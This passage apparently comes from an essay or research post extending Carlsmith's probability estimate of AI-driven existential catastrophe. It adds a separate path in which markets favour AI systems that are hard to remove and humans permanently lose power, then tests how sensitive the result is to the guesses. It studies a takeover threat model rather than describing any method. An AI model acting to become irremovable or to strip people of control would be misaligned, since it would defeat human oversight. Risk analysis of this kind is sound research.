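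The table covers only capable planners, so the reader has to add the risk from market selection separately. That risk can't be calculated from Carlsmith's premises and needs its own chain of probabilities. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that customers will keep favouring AI products that are hard to remove, a 30% chance that redesign and regulation will fail to reverse the trend, a 20% chance that people will then lose nearly all their power for good, and a 50% chance that this will happen by 2070. Each figure assumes the earlier events have happened, and the product is 0.9%.

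For simplicity, suppose none of these cases overlaps with a takeover by aware planners. If *a* is 95% and *c* is 2%, the total rises from 4.9% to 5.8%. But this increase of 0.9 percentage points is very sensitive to the four guesses. Raising each guess by half makes it 4.6 points, nearly as much as Carlsmith's whole estimate, while cutting each by a third makes it 0.2 points.
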